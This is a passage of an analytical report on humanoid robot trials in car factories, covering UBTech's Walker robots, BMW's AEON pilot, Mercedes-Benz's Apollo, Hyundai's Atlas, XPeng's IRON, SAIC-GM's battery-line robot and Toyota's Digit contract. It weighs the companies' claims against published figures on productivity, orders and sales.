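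The video does not seem to have appeared by 5 December. The accounts of the 3 December shareholder meeting by 凤凰网 and Modern Robotics & A.I. do not mention it, but that is only weak evidence. The two months end on 21 December. At the meeting, Musk repeated that outside deliveries would come around the end of 2027 and said he expected "a very useful robot" at scale around the fourth quarter of that year. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he also said that robots could reach homes in about a year, while 凤凰网 reports that industrial customers would come first and homes later, as production grows.

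## UBTech's Walker robots at Chinese carmakers

UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, sells humanoids to other companies. Unlike Tesla, it therefore has outside customers who could confirm or correct its claims, but they rarely do so in public. At least seven carmakers have tried its two-legged Walker robots since 2024. UBTech has to report its sales to the Hong Kong stock exchange, but neither it nor the carmakers seem to have published a success rate for the robots at any named car plant.

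The carmakers have mostly used early versions of the Walker. UBTech released the Walker S1 in 2024 to succeed the original Walker S. The S1 is just over 1.7 m tall and weighs 76 kg, according to The Star's *Dozens of humanoid robots capable of working together* (2025). The Walker S2 followed in 2025. It can lift 15 kg, reach from the floor to a height of 1.8 m and change its own battery. UBTech also sells wheeled humanoids under the name Cruzr.

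### Trials at seven carmakers

The electric-car maker Nio said on 22 February 2024 that it had tested the Walker S on its assembly line, according to Shenzhen Government Online. A video of the test showed the robot checking door locks, seat belts and headlight covers and sticking a badge on a car. This is one of the few trials that the carmaker itself announced.

Later in 2024, a variant called the Walker S Lite packed and secured cargo for 21 consecutive days at a Ningbo plant of Zeekr, Geely's luxury electric brand, according to UBTech figures reported by Shenzhen Government Online. The number of days doesn't show how many hours the robot worked. At eight hours a day, it would have worked for 168 hours, far longer than Xiaomi's robots did in March 2026, but at one hour a day the total would be only 21 hours.

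By September 2025 UBTech's partners also included BYD, Dongfeng Liuzhou, BAIC's electric-car business and FAW's separate joint ventures with Volkswagen and Audi. Zhang (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, says the robots were in these factories for "practical training", which suggests the second of the five stages, practice in the plant outside production.

| Carmaker | Date | Task | Robots and duration |
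|---|---|---|---|
| Nio | February 2024 | Inspection and fitting a badge | Unclear |
| Zeekr, Ningbo | 2024 | Packing and securing cargo | 21 consecutive days, number of robots unclear |
| Zeekr, Ningbo | Autumn 2024 to March 2025 | Sorting, carrying boxes, assembly, inspection | Several robots, then dozens, hours unclear |
| BYD, Dongfeng Liuzhou, FAW-Volkswagen in Qingdao, Audi FAW, BAIC | By September 2025 | "Practical training" | Unclear |
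| AJIN Industrial, a South Korean parts supplier | July 2026 | Agreement to test robots | No deployment reported |

A long list of partners is weak evidence unless it shows how many robots each plant used and for how long. The list would be the same whether one robot spent a week at each plant or 20 robots spent a year at each.

UBTech's agreement with AJIN is a plan that could easily be mistaken for a deployment. Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robot 'First Stock', Enters South Korean Automotive Production Line* (2026) describes a memorandum of understanding in which UBTech, its Korean partner and AJIN agreed to validate the Walker S2 and the wheeled Cruzr Y1, but its headline describes the robot as already on the line. No report of a deployment at AJIN seems to have appeared by early December.

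UBTech's other machines add to the confusion. Its logistics joint venture, UQI, specializes in driverless carts, forklifts and similar vehicles. According to Gasgoo, UQI has placed nearly 10,000 robots in car plants worldwide, and its clients include BYD, Zeekr and Honda. Most of these robots can't be humanoids, because UBTech sold only about 2,000 full-size humanoids to all customers between the start of 2024 and June 2026.

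UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* mentions wheeled humanoids for logistics and completed deliveries to Honda in the same sentence. But UBTech's logistics business had no revenue from full-size humanoids in those six months, so Honda probably received something else.

It is also unclear which carmakers have used the Walker S2. UBTech's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* describes the S2 sorting parts from racks in car plants but does not name the plants. *UBTech*, a short profile by MERICS, a German institute that researches China, attributes the deployments at BYD, Geely, Zeekr and FAW's joint ventures to earlier Walker models.

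### Dozens of robots in Ningbo

UBTech's largest reported trial at a carmaker took place at the same Zeekr plant. Several robots had been there since autumn 2024, and in early March 2025 UBTech announced a test with several dozen Walker S1 robots. They worked in the final assembly shop, the door assembly area, quality inspection and a parts-sorting zone, according to China Daily's *UBTECH robots transform production at Zeekr factory* (2025). Xinhua's *In a first, humanoid robots work as team in Chinese auto factory* (2025) lists sorting materials, moving boxes and assembling delicate parts among their tasks.

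Most of these tasks need only one robot at a time, but *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn* (Ma, 2025) describes a demonstration in which two robots lifted and carried a crate together, changing their route to avoid collisions. This is hard because the crate connects the robots. If one walks slightly faster, it pushes or pulls the other, which then has to adjust its steps to stay upright. Both also have to keep the crate level while their bodies sway.

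News reports disagree on how advanced the trial was. China Daily calls it "collaborative training", and heise's *UBTech* calls it a test. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that a full fleet had "officially commenced operational deployment" at Zeekr, but the same article quoted UBTech's founder as saying that the Walker S series was undergoing trials at Geely, BYD and two other companies. The founder's description is safer to rely on, since UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025* also refers to "field trials", which had entered "Phase 2.0".

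The description of dozens of robots working together comes from UBTech's own video, according to Newsgd. UBTech does not appear to have published how many parts the robots handled, how often they failed or how many people supervised them.

Zeekr probably did not buy most of the robots. UBTech's published growth rates imply that its total sales of full-size humanoids were three in 2024 and 45 in the first half of 2025. Dozens of robots at one plant in March would have accounted for most of those sales, so UBTech more likely brought its own. A carmaker risks little by lending floor space to a supplier. UBTech benefited from the data its Walkers collected in car plants, which heise reports it used to train its robots' reasoning model.

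On this evidence, the Ningbo robots were at the practice stage. Some may have reached a supervised trial on live production, but to confirm that, UBTech would have to say whether the parts they sorted and fitted went into cars for sale.

### How the robots divide the work

UBTech's BrainNet system coordinates the robots. Its top layer, the "super brain", is a large AI model that interprets a job, determines what must be done and monitors for signs of trouble. Below it, an "intelligent cerebellum" turns each decision into movements. Part of the system runs on remote computers and part on the robots, according to UBTech's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024*.

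In 2025 UBTech gave each robot software called Co-Agent, which lets it work alone or with the group. The company describes the robots by role, such as "Handling Agents" and "Sorting Agents". For example, if parts for the next ten cars arrive at once, the system could send one robot to fetch the bins, two others to sort the parts and a fourth to check the result. If a bin is late, a robot that would otherwise wait can help elsewhere.

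Dividing the work between two levels makes sense because they run at different speeds. By mid-2025 UBTech had cut the reasoning model's response time to under a second. That is fast enough to decide which robot fetches the next bin, but too slow to catch a part slipping from a robot's fingers, so a separate, faster network has to do that.

UBTech and many reports call this "swarm intelligence". Newsgd explains the term with ants and birds, which coordinate without a central leader. The super brain is something like a leader, so a closer comparison would be a dispatcher who sends out fairly independent drivers. That arrangement may suit a factory better than a leaderless swarm, because the plant's production system already tracks which car comes next and a dispatcher can use that information directly.

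Dividing a job among robots also creates more places for it to fail. If a part passes through four robots and each handles it correctly 95% of the time, only 81% of parts get through without a mistake. The group does better if other robots notice and correct mistakes, or if enough finished parts are in stock to cover a delay. A useful test of BrainNet would therefore compare the output of ten coordinated robots with that of ten working separately, but UBTech doesn't seem to have published one.

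### Sorting parts and checking kits

Zeekr uses its sorting zone for set parts supply (SPS). Workers put all the parts one car needs at a station into a kit, so that the person on the line doesn't have to choose between similar parts. SPS is a form of sequencing, like Xiaomi's panel sorting and Figure 03's job at BMW.

The robot has to find the right part, grasp it and put it in the right kit. In mid-2025 UBTech was still looking for ways to pick parts out of a disordered pile, which it called the most complex problem in SPS sorting. By the end of the year it was using two methods. One calculates possible grips from a model of the object, and the other uses a VLA trained on examples.

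UBTech also reported that its vision system could locate parts to within millimetres "at an accuracy of 99.5%" in changing light and in piles. This figure doesn't cover picking parts up or putting them in the right place. At that rate, about 10% of 20-part kits would involve at least one vision error.

UBTech has also given the Walker S2 inspection work. The robot checks whether kits are complete, plugs a charging connector in and out, and looks for leaks in air-conditioning systems. Its results go straight into the plant's production system, so a worker could add a missing part before the kit reaches the line.

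A success rate would be a poor measure of this inspection work. If one kit in 100 is incomplete, a robot that approved every kit would be right 99% of the time but would catch none of the incomplete ones. A plant needs to know what share of incomplete kits the robot finds and how often it rejects a complete one. UBTech does not appear to have published either figure for any of its inspection jobs.

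Sorting and inspection could still work well together. If a robot placed 99% of parts correctly, about 82% of 20-part kits would have no mistakes, as with a 20-slot trolley at BMW. If a second robot found nine out of ten misplaced parts and somebody corrected them, the share would rise to about 98%. This assumes the two robots make unrelated mistakes. If they have the same cameras and software, the inspector may well misidentify the same parts as the sorter.

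UBTech has reported only one success rate for a relevant task, from laboratory tests in the first half of 2026. Its robots, fitted with extra cameras on their wrists, succeeded in 75% of attempts to pick up a part, load it, unload it and put it down. If these four steps were equally difficult, each would succeed about 93% of the time. Xiaomi reported 98% for its own loading job in July 2026, but its nuts came from a feeder, while the parts in UBTech's tests arrived in varying positions.

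UBTech described the 75% figure as a preliminary validation. The figure is low enough to be believable, and it suggests the company's robots were probably not yet loading machines reliably in car plants without close supervision.

### How the Walker S2 changes its battery

The Walker S2 monitors its charge and walks to a swap station when it runs low. It reaches behind its back, takes out an empty battery, puts it in a free charging slot and inserts a full one. It carries two batteries, so it stays on while one is out. UBTech says the process takes three minutes and needs no human help. According to the company's sales brochure, the robot can also select charging instead of a swap, depending on how urgent its task is.

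Swapping batteries could be an advantage on long shifts. If a charge lasted two hours, a three-minute swap would take up about 2.4% of the robot's time, not counting the walk. A robot that had to charge for an hour after every two hours of work would spend a third of its time charging. During Xiaomi's eight-hour shift, one robot kept working while the other charged.

UBTech advertises that its Walker robots can work around the clock because of their battery system. Broken cables, dropped parts and software faults would still interrupt their work, and UBTech has not reported how often these occur.

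On 29 November 2026 UBTech unveiled the Walker S3, which has more onboard computing power and a longer operating time, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) gives a battery swap time of 30 seconds and a weight of 59.3 kg, about 14% less than the S2. If the battery were swapped every two hours, the faster swap would increase the share of time available for work only slightly, from 97.6% to 99.6%, and would not fix the robot's main problem, which is how slowly it works.

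### Half as productive as a worker

In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. That range applied only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control (Ngo, 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). UBTech aims to reach 80% by 2027, according to MERICS. The company does not appear to have published a newer figure, even with the launch of the S3.

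Tam's estimate is credible because he had no obvious reason to make his own product look slow, but it is vague. He may have compared only working speed, or he may have compared the number of boxes stacked correctly over a whole shift, which would reflect pauses and mistakes. If he left out the pauses, the robots' real output is lower still.

| Robot's productivity | Robots needed to match one worker at a station | Time for a job that takes a worker 76 seconds | Eight-hour worker shifts covered by one robot running 24 hours |
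|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 253 seconds | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 152 seconds | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 95 seconds | 2.4 |

A single station on the line that needs two robots working at 50% of a worker's speed would still need two at 80% if the worker has no time to spare. At 80%, a robot takes 95 seconds to do a 76-second job, so one robot alone would fall behind. The improvement is more useful where robots can share a larger pool of work, such as stacking boxes, where five robots at 80% can do as much as four people.

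Working around the clock can make up for a robot's lower speed, but only on tasks that can wait. At half a worker's speed, a robot could stack as many boxes in the 16 hours between two day shifts as a person stacks in an eight-hour shift. It couldn't use those hours to install parts in cars that had already left the line. This may be why UBTech concentrates on handling, sorting and inspection.

The ratio also affects demand forecasts. Wan Xin, head of strategy at UQI, which sells robots, predicted that replacing 15% of the more than five million people who work in Chinese car manufacturing would require at least 750,000 humanoids. His figure assumes that one robot replaces one worker, which UBTech's own estimate of 30% to 50% productivity doesn't support. At that productivity, matching those workers' output in the same hours would take 1.5 to 2.5 million robots. If the robots ran day and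 night at 50%, about 500,000 would be enough.

UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 works out at about 641,000 yuan per robot, including services, down from about 760,000 in 2025. At the 2026 average, the two to four robots needed to match one worker during a shift would cost 1.3 to 2.6 million yuan.

Tam said companies order them anyway because they fear falling behind. If Tesla gained an advantage from its own humanoids, he suggested, BYD would not want to be left without any. A carmaker might reasonably buy a few robots for this reason, to learn how to use them before they are good enough, but it would be a poor reason to buy hundreds. Jacobs notes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that most deployments so far are demonstrations.

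### Orders and data-collection centres

UBTech had nearly 400 million yuan in contracts for Walker robots by early September 2025, according to Gasgoo, and over 630 million by late October, according to TechNode (2025). It reported 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million) in humanoid robot orders for the whole year, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

Many of the robots went to data-collection centres rather than factories. People there operate the robots or demonstrate tasks to them, and the recordings become training data for AI models. UBTech does not seem to have published how many robots went to each, but its announced contracts give a rough idea.

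| Buyer or project | Value in million yuan | Share of 2025 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Data-collection centre in Guangxi | 126 | 9% |
| Data-collection centre in Zigong | 159 | 11% |
| Data-collection centre and AI education project in Fangchenggang | 264 | 19% |
| Data-collection centre in Jiujiang | 143 | 10% |
| Unnamed Chinese company | 250 | 18% |
| Everything else | 458 | 33% |

The four projects total 692 million yuan, or about half of the year's orders. TechNode reported the Guangxi contract, UBTech (2025) announced the one in Zigong, and KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* covers Fangchenggang, where part of the money is for education. The Jiujiang figure comes from OFweek, a Chinese technology site. *UBTECH secures record humanoid robot order* (Zhang, 2025) describes the buyer of the 250-million-yuan order as a "major domestic enterprise".

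Data centres probably made up an even larger share of the later orders. UBTech's total rose by about 670 million yuan between late October and the end of November. If the Zigong, Fangchenggang and Jiujiang contracts all came in during those weeks, they account for 566 million yuan of that increase, or 84%.

So car plants can have placed at most about half of the orders, and their real share is likely much smaller, because that half also includes orders from electronics factories, warehouses, universities and possibly more data centres.

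These sales are real, and the recordings may improve the robots. UBTech describes a cycle in which more data leads to better models, wider use and then more data. But a robot at a data-collection centre doesn't have to keep up with an assembly line or match a worker's output, so an order from a centre is no evidence that the robot can. A country also needs a limited number of centres. If factories don't start buying before the centres have enough robots, UBTech's orders could fall sharply.

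### Robots sold and robots at work

UBTech's results give only yearly or half-yearly totals and growth rates, from which the earlier numbers follow.

| Period | Full-size humanoids sold |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 |
| First half of 2025 | 45 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,034 |
| First half of 2026 | 921 |

UBTech emphasises that its sales in early 2026 were 20 times those of a year earlier, but they were 11% below those of the previous six months. The drop may reflect the timing of orders rather than weaker demand, because several data centres wanted their robots by the end of 2025, which would have moved sales into that half-year.

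These robots include Tiangong Xingzhe, a full-size model that UBTech sells alongside the Walker. In 2025 the company expected to deliver more than 300 of them for education and research alone, according to Gasgoo.

The results do not show how many robots went to carmakers. In the first half of 2026, 96% of the revenue from full-size humanoids came from a category called "other sector-tailored" robots, and the rest came from education. The larger category could include robots for car plants, data centres or reception work in exhibition halls. UBTech may also have earned much of that revenue by filling old orders. Its 2025 orders exceeded that year's humanoid revenue by about 580 million yuan, and its revenue in the next six months was 590 million.

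Production capacity is an even weaker indicator of how much the robots are used. UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 that can build 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTech's production target for 2026 is also 10,000, nearly 11 times the number it sold in the first half of the year. The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026) argues that Chinese makers will find it harder to attract enough customers than to build the robots.

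The largest reported number of robots at work in a car plant is still the "dozens" in a test at Zeekr in March 2025. UBTech has sold almost 2,000 humanoids since that half-year ended, but it does not seem to have said how many work regular shifts at any carmaker.

### Disputed figures and a disputed video

China Daily put UBTech's contracts in September 2025 at nearly 4 billion yuan, ten times Gasgoo's figure, but the later totals of 630 million and 1.4 billion yuan show that Gasgoo was right. MERICS says UBTech produced 500 robots in 2025. That number was the company's delivery target for the Walker S2 that November, whereas the annual results report 1,079 sales across all full-size models.

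Revenue deserves more weight than order announcements, and cash received deserves more still, because customers don't always pay. UBTech recorded 91 million yuan of credit impairment losses in the first half of 2026, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. These losses are money the company no longer expects to collect. They cover all of UBTech's products, from humanoids to cat litter boxes, so they don't show whether humanoid buyers in particular failed to pay.

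The best-known dispute was over a November 2025 video in which UBTech showed several hundred Walker S2 robots standing and moving in rows in a warehouse. Brett Adcock of Figure wrote on X that only the robot in front was real, pointing to the reflections of ceiling lights on the others' heads. UBTech rejected the accusation and released drone footage of the same scene.

UBTech's sales make its account more likely. A company that sold 1,034 humanoids in six months could easily have had several hundred in a warehouse at once and would have had little need to fake them. Adcock also runs a competitor. But the dispute was about whether the robots existed, which is easier to establish than whether they can do a job in a car plant at a useful speed.

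## Pilots at BMW Leipzig, Mercedes-Benz, Hyundai, XPeng and SAIC-GM

Several other projects are smaller or at an earlier stage than those at Xiaomi and BMW's Spartanburg plant. BMW has started a second pilot in Leipzig, and Mercedes-Benz is testing a robot from Texas. Hyundai and XPeng have humanoids developed within their own groups. SAIC-GM, General Motors' joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC, has a very fast robot on a battery line, but it may not be a humanoid.

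### AEON at BMW Leipzig

Hexagon Robotics, the Zurich-based robot division of the measuring-technology company Hexagon, makes AEON, the robot at Leipzig. It is 1.65 m tall and weighs 60 kg, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Its two legs end in wheels instead of feet, so it rolls across even floors and steps only when it has to, according to The Robot Report. It can lift 8 kg, or 15 kg briefly, according to heise's *Pilot project*. That is less than the 20 kg Figure 02 could carry.

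Arnaud Robert, Hexagon Robotics' president, told BMWBLOG that the company had tested several ways of moving and found wheels by far the most efficient on a flat factory floor. *Why is BMW using humanoid robots?* (2026) reports that the legs still bend, which helps the robot reach low objects.

BMW planned to use two AEONs at once in Leipzig, each on a different task. It seems to have had two robots in Spartanburg as well, where BMWBLOG reports that one Figure 02 worked while the other charged. The Leipzig pilot was also the first time any carmaker had used AEON, according to The Next Web (2026).

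The two companies have used similar words for quite different steps of the project.

| Date | Step | How the companies described it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First test in the plant | "Initial test deployment" (BMW) |
| February 2026 | Public announcement, with the pilot still to come | BMW "deploys" AEON in production in Germany (Hexagon) |
| April 2026 | Second test planned | "Further test deployment" (BMW) |
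| 12 June 2026 | Pilot phase begins | AEON "begins performing production tasks" (Hexagon) |
| End of 2026 | Target for both tasks | AEON "will be deployed in production" (Hexagon) |

Readers who saw only the February headline could easily think the robots were already at work. The June announcement, Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), is also confusing because it reports that AEON has started production tasks but gives the end of the year as the date it will be in production. Both can be true if the robot handled some real parts in June while BMW still treated the work as a trial. The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *Einmal beibringen, überall können*, called the June step the next test phase.

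The companies' plans cover battery assembly and the production of exterior parts. The dpa-AFX report *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) lists both as part of the pilot that began in June. But according to Hexagon's announcement, the battery work takes place in the "Innovation Garage" and should move into the factory in later pilot activities. The battery task was therefore still practice in June, and only the work on exterior parts could have been a trial on live production.

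#### Carrying spoilers between lines

In the best-described task, AEON picks up a car spoiler at one line and takes it to another about 100 feet (30 m) away, according to Robert's interview with Koetsier (2026) in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*. This is a sensible job for a robot with both arms and wheels, because a fixed robot arm couldn't carry the spoiler that far and an ordinary driverless cart couldn't pick it up.

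Speed matters here because BMW's assembly lines produce a car every 55 to 56 seconds, according to BMWBLOG. If every car needs one spoiler and the robot carries them one at a time, it has about 55 seconds for each. At AEON's top speed of 2.5 metres per second, the round trip takes about 24 seconds, which leaves 31 for picking up the spoiler and putting it down. A robot that moved at an ordinary human walking pace of 1.4 metres per second would need 44 seconds for the trip, which would leave 11.

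AEON probably can't travel at top speed the whole way, since it has to accelerate, turn and slow down near people. BMW could make the job easier by giving the robot a trolley for several spoilers, or by keeping a small stock at the receiving line. The companies have not said which arrangement they use or how many spoilers the robot delivers an hour.

BMW is enthusiastic about humanoids but does not expect AEON to work on the moving assembly line, where workers climb into passing cars. When a visitor to the launch event in Munich asked whether robots could do the same, BMW answered, "I cannot see this in the near future".

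#### Battery assembly and door scanning

Battery assembly is a practical place for BMW to try robots because the work is repetitive and workers who handle high-voltage batteries wear cumbersome protective gear. AEON has limited strength, and complete car battery modules often weigh well over 8 kg, so the robot more likely handles module parts than finished modules.

At the Munich event, AEON also demonstrated a third task, inspecting a car door with a laser scanner. The robot rolled up to the door and scanned it without help, looking for surface defects and errors in how the parts fitted together. The scanner records a million points per second with a resolution of 50 microns (0.05 mm).

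At a million points per second, scanning a square metre of door with points 0.05 mm apart would require 400 million points and take almost seven minutes. With points half a millimetre apart, it would take four seconds. The 50 microns may therefore describe how accurately the scanner measures depth, or BMW may want to scan only small areas, such as the gap around the door, at full detail.

Robert said a robot scans a door the same way every time, whereas people make mistakes and start again. That consistency is an advantage, but the results would also depend on how many defects the robot misses and how many good doors it rejects, and Hexagon gave neither figure.

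#### Twenty demonstrations or two thousand

Hexagon trains AEON partly in simulation and partly on recordings of teleoperated work. Robert told the audience in Munich that about 20 demonstrations are enough for the robot to do a task on its own. But BMW's robotics team recorded about 2,000 demonstrations for a single task, picking parts out of a bin, and then trained the model overnight.

If one demonstration takes 30 seconds, 20 take ten minutes and 2,000 take nearly 17 hours. The difference may come from the task, because parts in a bin lie in many positions, or from the reliability each company wanted. Twenty examples may be enough for a robot to succeed most of the time, but on a production line it must also handle the rare awkward cases. Even 17 hours is not much for a new station. A BMW engineer said the project, which took about a week, was quicker than conventional automation.

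At the event, Robert also said "We see very, very little hallucination", meaning that the robot's AI rarely misjudges what is in front of it. He gave no error rate, so this claim is harder to assess. Hexagon also reports that AEON changes its own battery in 23 seconds, compared with a reported 30 seconds for UBTech's Walker S3.

#### The results so far

On 12 June, BMW showed journalists how it trains the robots, and Freie Presse's *Humanoide Roboter bei BMW in Leipzig vorgestellt* (2026) reported that they were to improve production from the summer. Neither BMW nor Hexagon seems to have published any measure of the improvement since. In October, Robert named cycle time and human intervention as the metrics that matter most to Hexagon. Both are good choices, and Figure used them in Spartanburg along with a third, but Hexagon has not published values for either.

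By 28 November, Hexagon Robotics (2026) had listed no further news releases about BMW, although it had announced AEON's training at Volvo's plant in Ghent two days earlier. The companies may have been waiting to announce the production start at the end of the year, but with about a month left, there was no public sign of whether BMW would meet its target.

In June, the work on exterior parts probably reached the third of the five stages, a supervised trial on live production. To confirm this, BMW would have to say that the spoilers went onto cars for sale. The battery task was at the second stage then and may have moved on since.

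### Apollo at Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz announced in March 2024 that it would test Apollo, a humanoid robot made by the Texan company Apptronik. According to Apptronik, the two-legged robot is about 1.73 m tall and can lift around 25 kg. Its main task is to bring parts to the line for workers to fit, and it can also sort components or give them a first check.

At the testing site in Berlin-Marienfelde, Apollo helps employees with repetitive logistics and manufacturing tasks, according to *BMW Deploys Figure 03 in Spartanburg*. Mercedes-Benz develops and tries out production methods there before they go to its other plants. Apollo can practise on real parts without holding up a production line, which makes the tests safer but less informative about whether it could keep up with one.

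In March 2025 Mercedes-Benz said that experienced production workers had taught Apollo its tasks by teleoperation, and that the robot could now do some of them autonomously. It did not say how many robots it had, how fast they worked or how often they failed. It also announced that it had invested in Apptronik, putting the sum in the low tens of millions of euros.

The investment makes Mercedes-Benz a less independent source on Apollo than BMW was on Figure. As a part-owner of its supplier, Mercedes-Benz gains if the robots look successful, although it would also lose money by filling its plants with robots that don't work. On this evidence, Apollo is at the second stage, practice outside production.

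### Atlas at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor Group has controlled the American robot maker Boston Dynamics since 2021 and will be the first large customer for its humanoid, Atlas. Boston Dynamics presented the production version at the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026. The two-legged robot is 1.9 m tall, weighs 90 kg and can lift 50 kg, more than three times as much as UBTech's Walker S2. It runs for about four hours on a charge and changes its own battery.

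Hyundai wants Atlas to begin with parts sequencing, the same kind of work that Figure 03 is learning at BMW. An earlier Atlas practised it in October 2025 at Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, where the American television programme *60 Minutes* filmed it sorting roof racks for the assembly line without human help. Roof racks are long and awkward to turn in a confined space, so this was a more realistic exercise than moving small boxes. The film was too short to establish a success rate, and Hyundai did not release one with it.

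The group's timetable is slower than most of its competitors'. Hyundai planned to open a training centre for the robots in the United States in 2026 and to start using Atlas for sequencing in Georgia in 2028. Atlas would start assembling components by 2030 and later take on jobs with heavy loads or complicated movements. Hyundai said it would begin with tasks where the benefits for safety and quality were proven, so the dates depend on results as well as on production.

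Hyundai's plan allows at least two years between the first practice in the plant and the first regular job. Figure took about eight months to go from the announcement of its first test at BMW to live production, but with a single task and at most two robots.

Hyundai also announced a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. But Atlas remains at the second stage until it starts regular shifts.

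#### The union's objections

Hyundai's plan caused the most open labour dispute over any of these robots. On 22 January 2026, about two weeks after the presentation in Las Vegas, the union representing Hyundai's workers in South Korea told its members that it would not allow a single robot into the plants without an agreement with management. It warned of a severe shock to employment.

One of the union's arguments was about cost. It estimated that covering a job around the clock takes three workers at about 100 million won each per year, or 300 million won (roughly $200,000) in total, while a robot would need only maintenance once Hyundai had paid for it. The union concluded that management would find robots hard to resist.

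This calculation assumes that one robot does as much in 24 hours as three people do in three shifts. UBTech estimated that its robots were 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. At that rate, a robot that never stopped would save 90 to 150 million won a year before the costs of purchase, maintenance and supervision. Boston Dynamics has not given a comparable figure for Atlas, which may be faster. The union's fear is reasonable as a forecast for the 2030s, but the robots that carmakers have tested so far would each save far less than 300 million won a year.

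The union also complained that Hyundai was already moving production to Georgia, at the expense of plants in South Korea. Its threat to keep robots out has little force at the Georgia plant, where the first Atlas robots are due to work, because it does not negotiate for the American workforce. If the robots made it cheaper to build cars in Georgia, Hyundai would have another reason to move production there, and Korean workers could lose jobs even if no robots were used in Korean factories.

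Hyundai responded that robots would take over dangerous, heavy and repetitive tasks, while people would train, maintain and supervise them. BMW similarly says that AEON's purpose in Leipzig is to support people, not replace them.

The answer plausibly describes the tasks but doesn't address the number of jobs. A robot that needed one full-time supervisor would save no labour, so no carmaker would keep buying it. If one technician can look after five robots and each robot does one worker's job, four of every five jobs at those stations disappear unless the plant builds more cars or moves people elsewhere. The union could reasonably ask Hyundai to guarantee those moves in writing. Management could argue that it can't promise numbers for a machine that has not yet worked a regular shift.

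### IRON at XPeng

The Chinese electric-car maker XPeng develops its own two-legged humanoid, IRON. When it introduced the robot in November 2024, XPeng said IRON was already working on production of the P7+ saloon at its Guangzhou plant. The company did not give the number of robots, their hours or their success rate, so outsiders could not tell whether IRON was doing regular production work or only practising.

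A year later XPeng's founder and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, was much more cautious. He presented a new version of the robot in November 2025 and said that its first commercial jobs would be as a guide, a shop assistant and an inspector. The steelmaker Baosteel was to try it for inspection. XPeng aimed to start mass production at the end of 2026, but He Xiaopeng did not expect the first robots to tighten screws in car plants.

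His reason was that robot hands wore out after only about a month in screw-tightening trials, and it made little economic sense to keep replacing such an expensive part in a country where factory labour is fairly cheap. Musk later called the same lifetime unacceptable for Optimus. XPeng's experience also makes Xiaomi's choice of task look sensible, since Xiaomi's robots leave the tightening to a machine.

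He's account is among the more credible statements from any humanoid maker because it contradicted the company's announcement from the year before. It is also specific enough to be useful to other carmakers. A robot that wore out a pair of hands every month would need 24 new hands a year, and each replacement would stop the station or require a spare robot.

IRON has been more successful on stage. It walked so smoothly at its November 2025 presentation that many viewers suspected there was a person inside, so XPeng's staff cut open the covering on one of its legs to show the machinery. But walking well on a flat stage has little to do with turning a screw correctly several thousand times.

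IRON's factory work reached the second stage at most. XPeng deserves some credit for explaining why it went no further, because companies rarely give reasons for dropping a use they have advertised.

### The battery-line robot at SAIC-GM

SAIC-GM and the Shanghai robot maker Zhiyuan, known abroad as AgiBot, jointly developed a robot called "Nengzai No. 1". Zhiyuan announced in the summer of 2026 that the robot had been working since March on the line that makes batteries for the Buick E7, according to Gasgoo. The robot positions parts to within 0.1 mm and takes about two seconds per unit, presumably a battery cell. Its vision system can process images of several cells in one second.

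It is unclear whether this robot is a humanoid. Gasgoo describes it in an article about humanoids and other "cyber workers" but does not mention a head, arms or legs. Zhiyuan's humanoids include models on legs and on wheels, so the maker's name is not enough to tell whether this robot is one.

Its speed suggests a more specialised machine. A robot that moved one cell at a time would have to reach, grip, carry and release it in two seconds, 14,400 times in an eight-hour shift. Figure's robots had about 12 seconds for each part in Spartanburg. Lifting several cells at once with a wide gripper would be easier. Eight cells every 16 seconds, for example, also averages two seconds each. The ability to locate several cells in one second would suit that method, but human-like hands would not be much use for it.

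The robot could still have a humanoid upper body with special grippers, perhaps on a fixed or wheeled base. But until SAIC-GM or Zhiyuan describes it more fully, it is safer to treat it as an AI-controlled industrial robot and not to compare its speed with that of Xiaomi's or Figure's humanoids.

The published figures also don't include a success rate. The 0.1 mm precision is 50 times finer than the 5 mm BMW required in Spartanburg, but it describes how exactly the robot can position a cell when everything goes right. At 14,400 cells a shift, a robot that dropped or misplaced one in 1,000 would make about 14 mistakes in that time.

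Whatever its shape, the robot may have progressed further than most of the humanoids. If it has worked on a mass-production line every day since March, it has reached at least the fourth stage, regular shifts at a station. But Zhiyuan has a commercial interest in presenting the robot as that advanced, and the reported figures do not include the number of shifts or batteries.

### A paid contract at Toyota, and two at suppliers

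Toyota's Canadian subsidiary tested Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, for about a year. In February 2026, it signed a contract to pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Press reports put the number of robots at seven. Their job at the plant in Woodstock, Ontario, is to unload boxes of parts from an automated tugger, a small driverless train that brings supplies to the workers.

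The contract is better evidence than another pilot would be, because Toyota had a year to watch the robots before it agreed to pay. The evidence is still limited, because unloading boxes is simpler than loading a welding fixture. The boxes are similar, and an error of a centimetre rarely matters. A service contract also leaves most of the risk with Agility, since Toyota can stop paying more easily than it could resell seven robots. The announcement did not include a success rate or the price.

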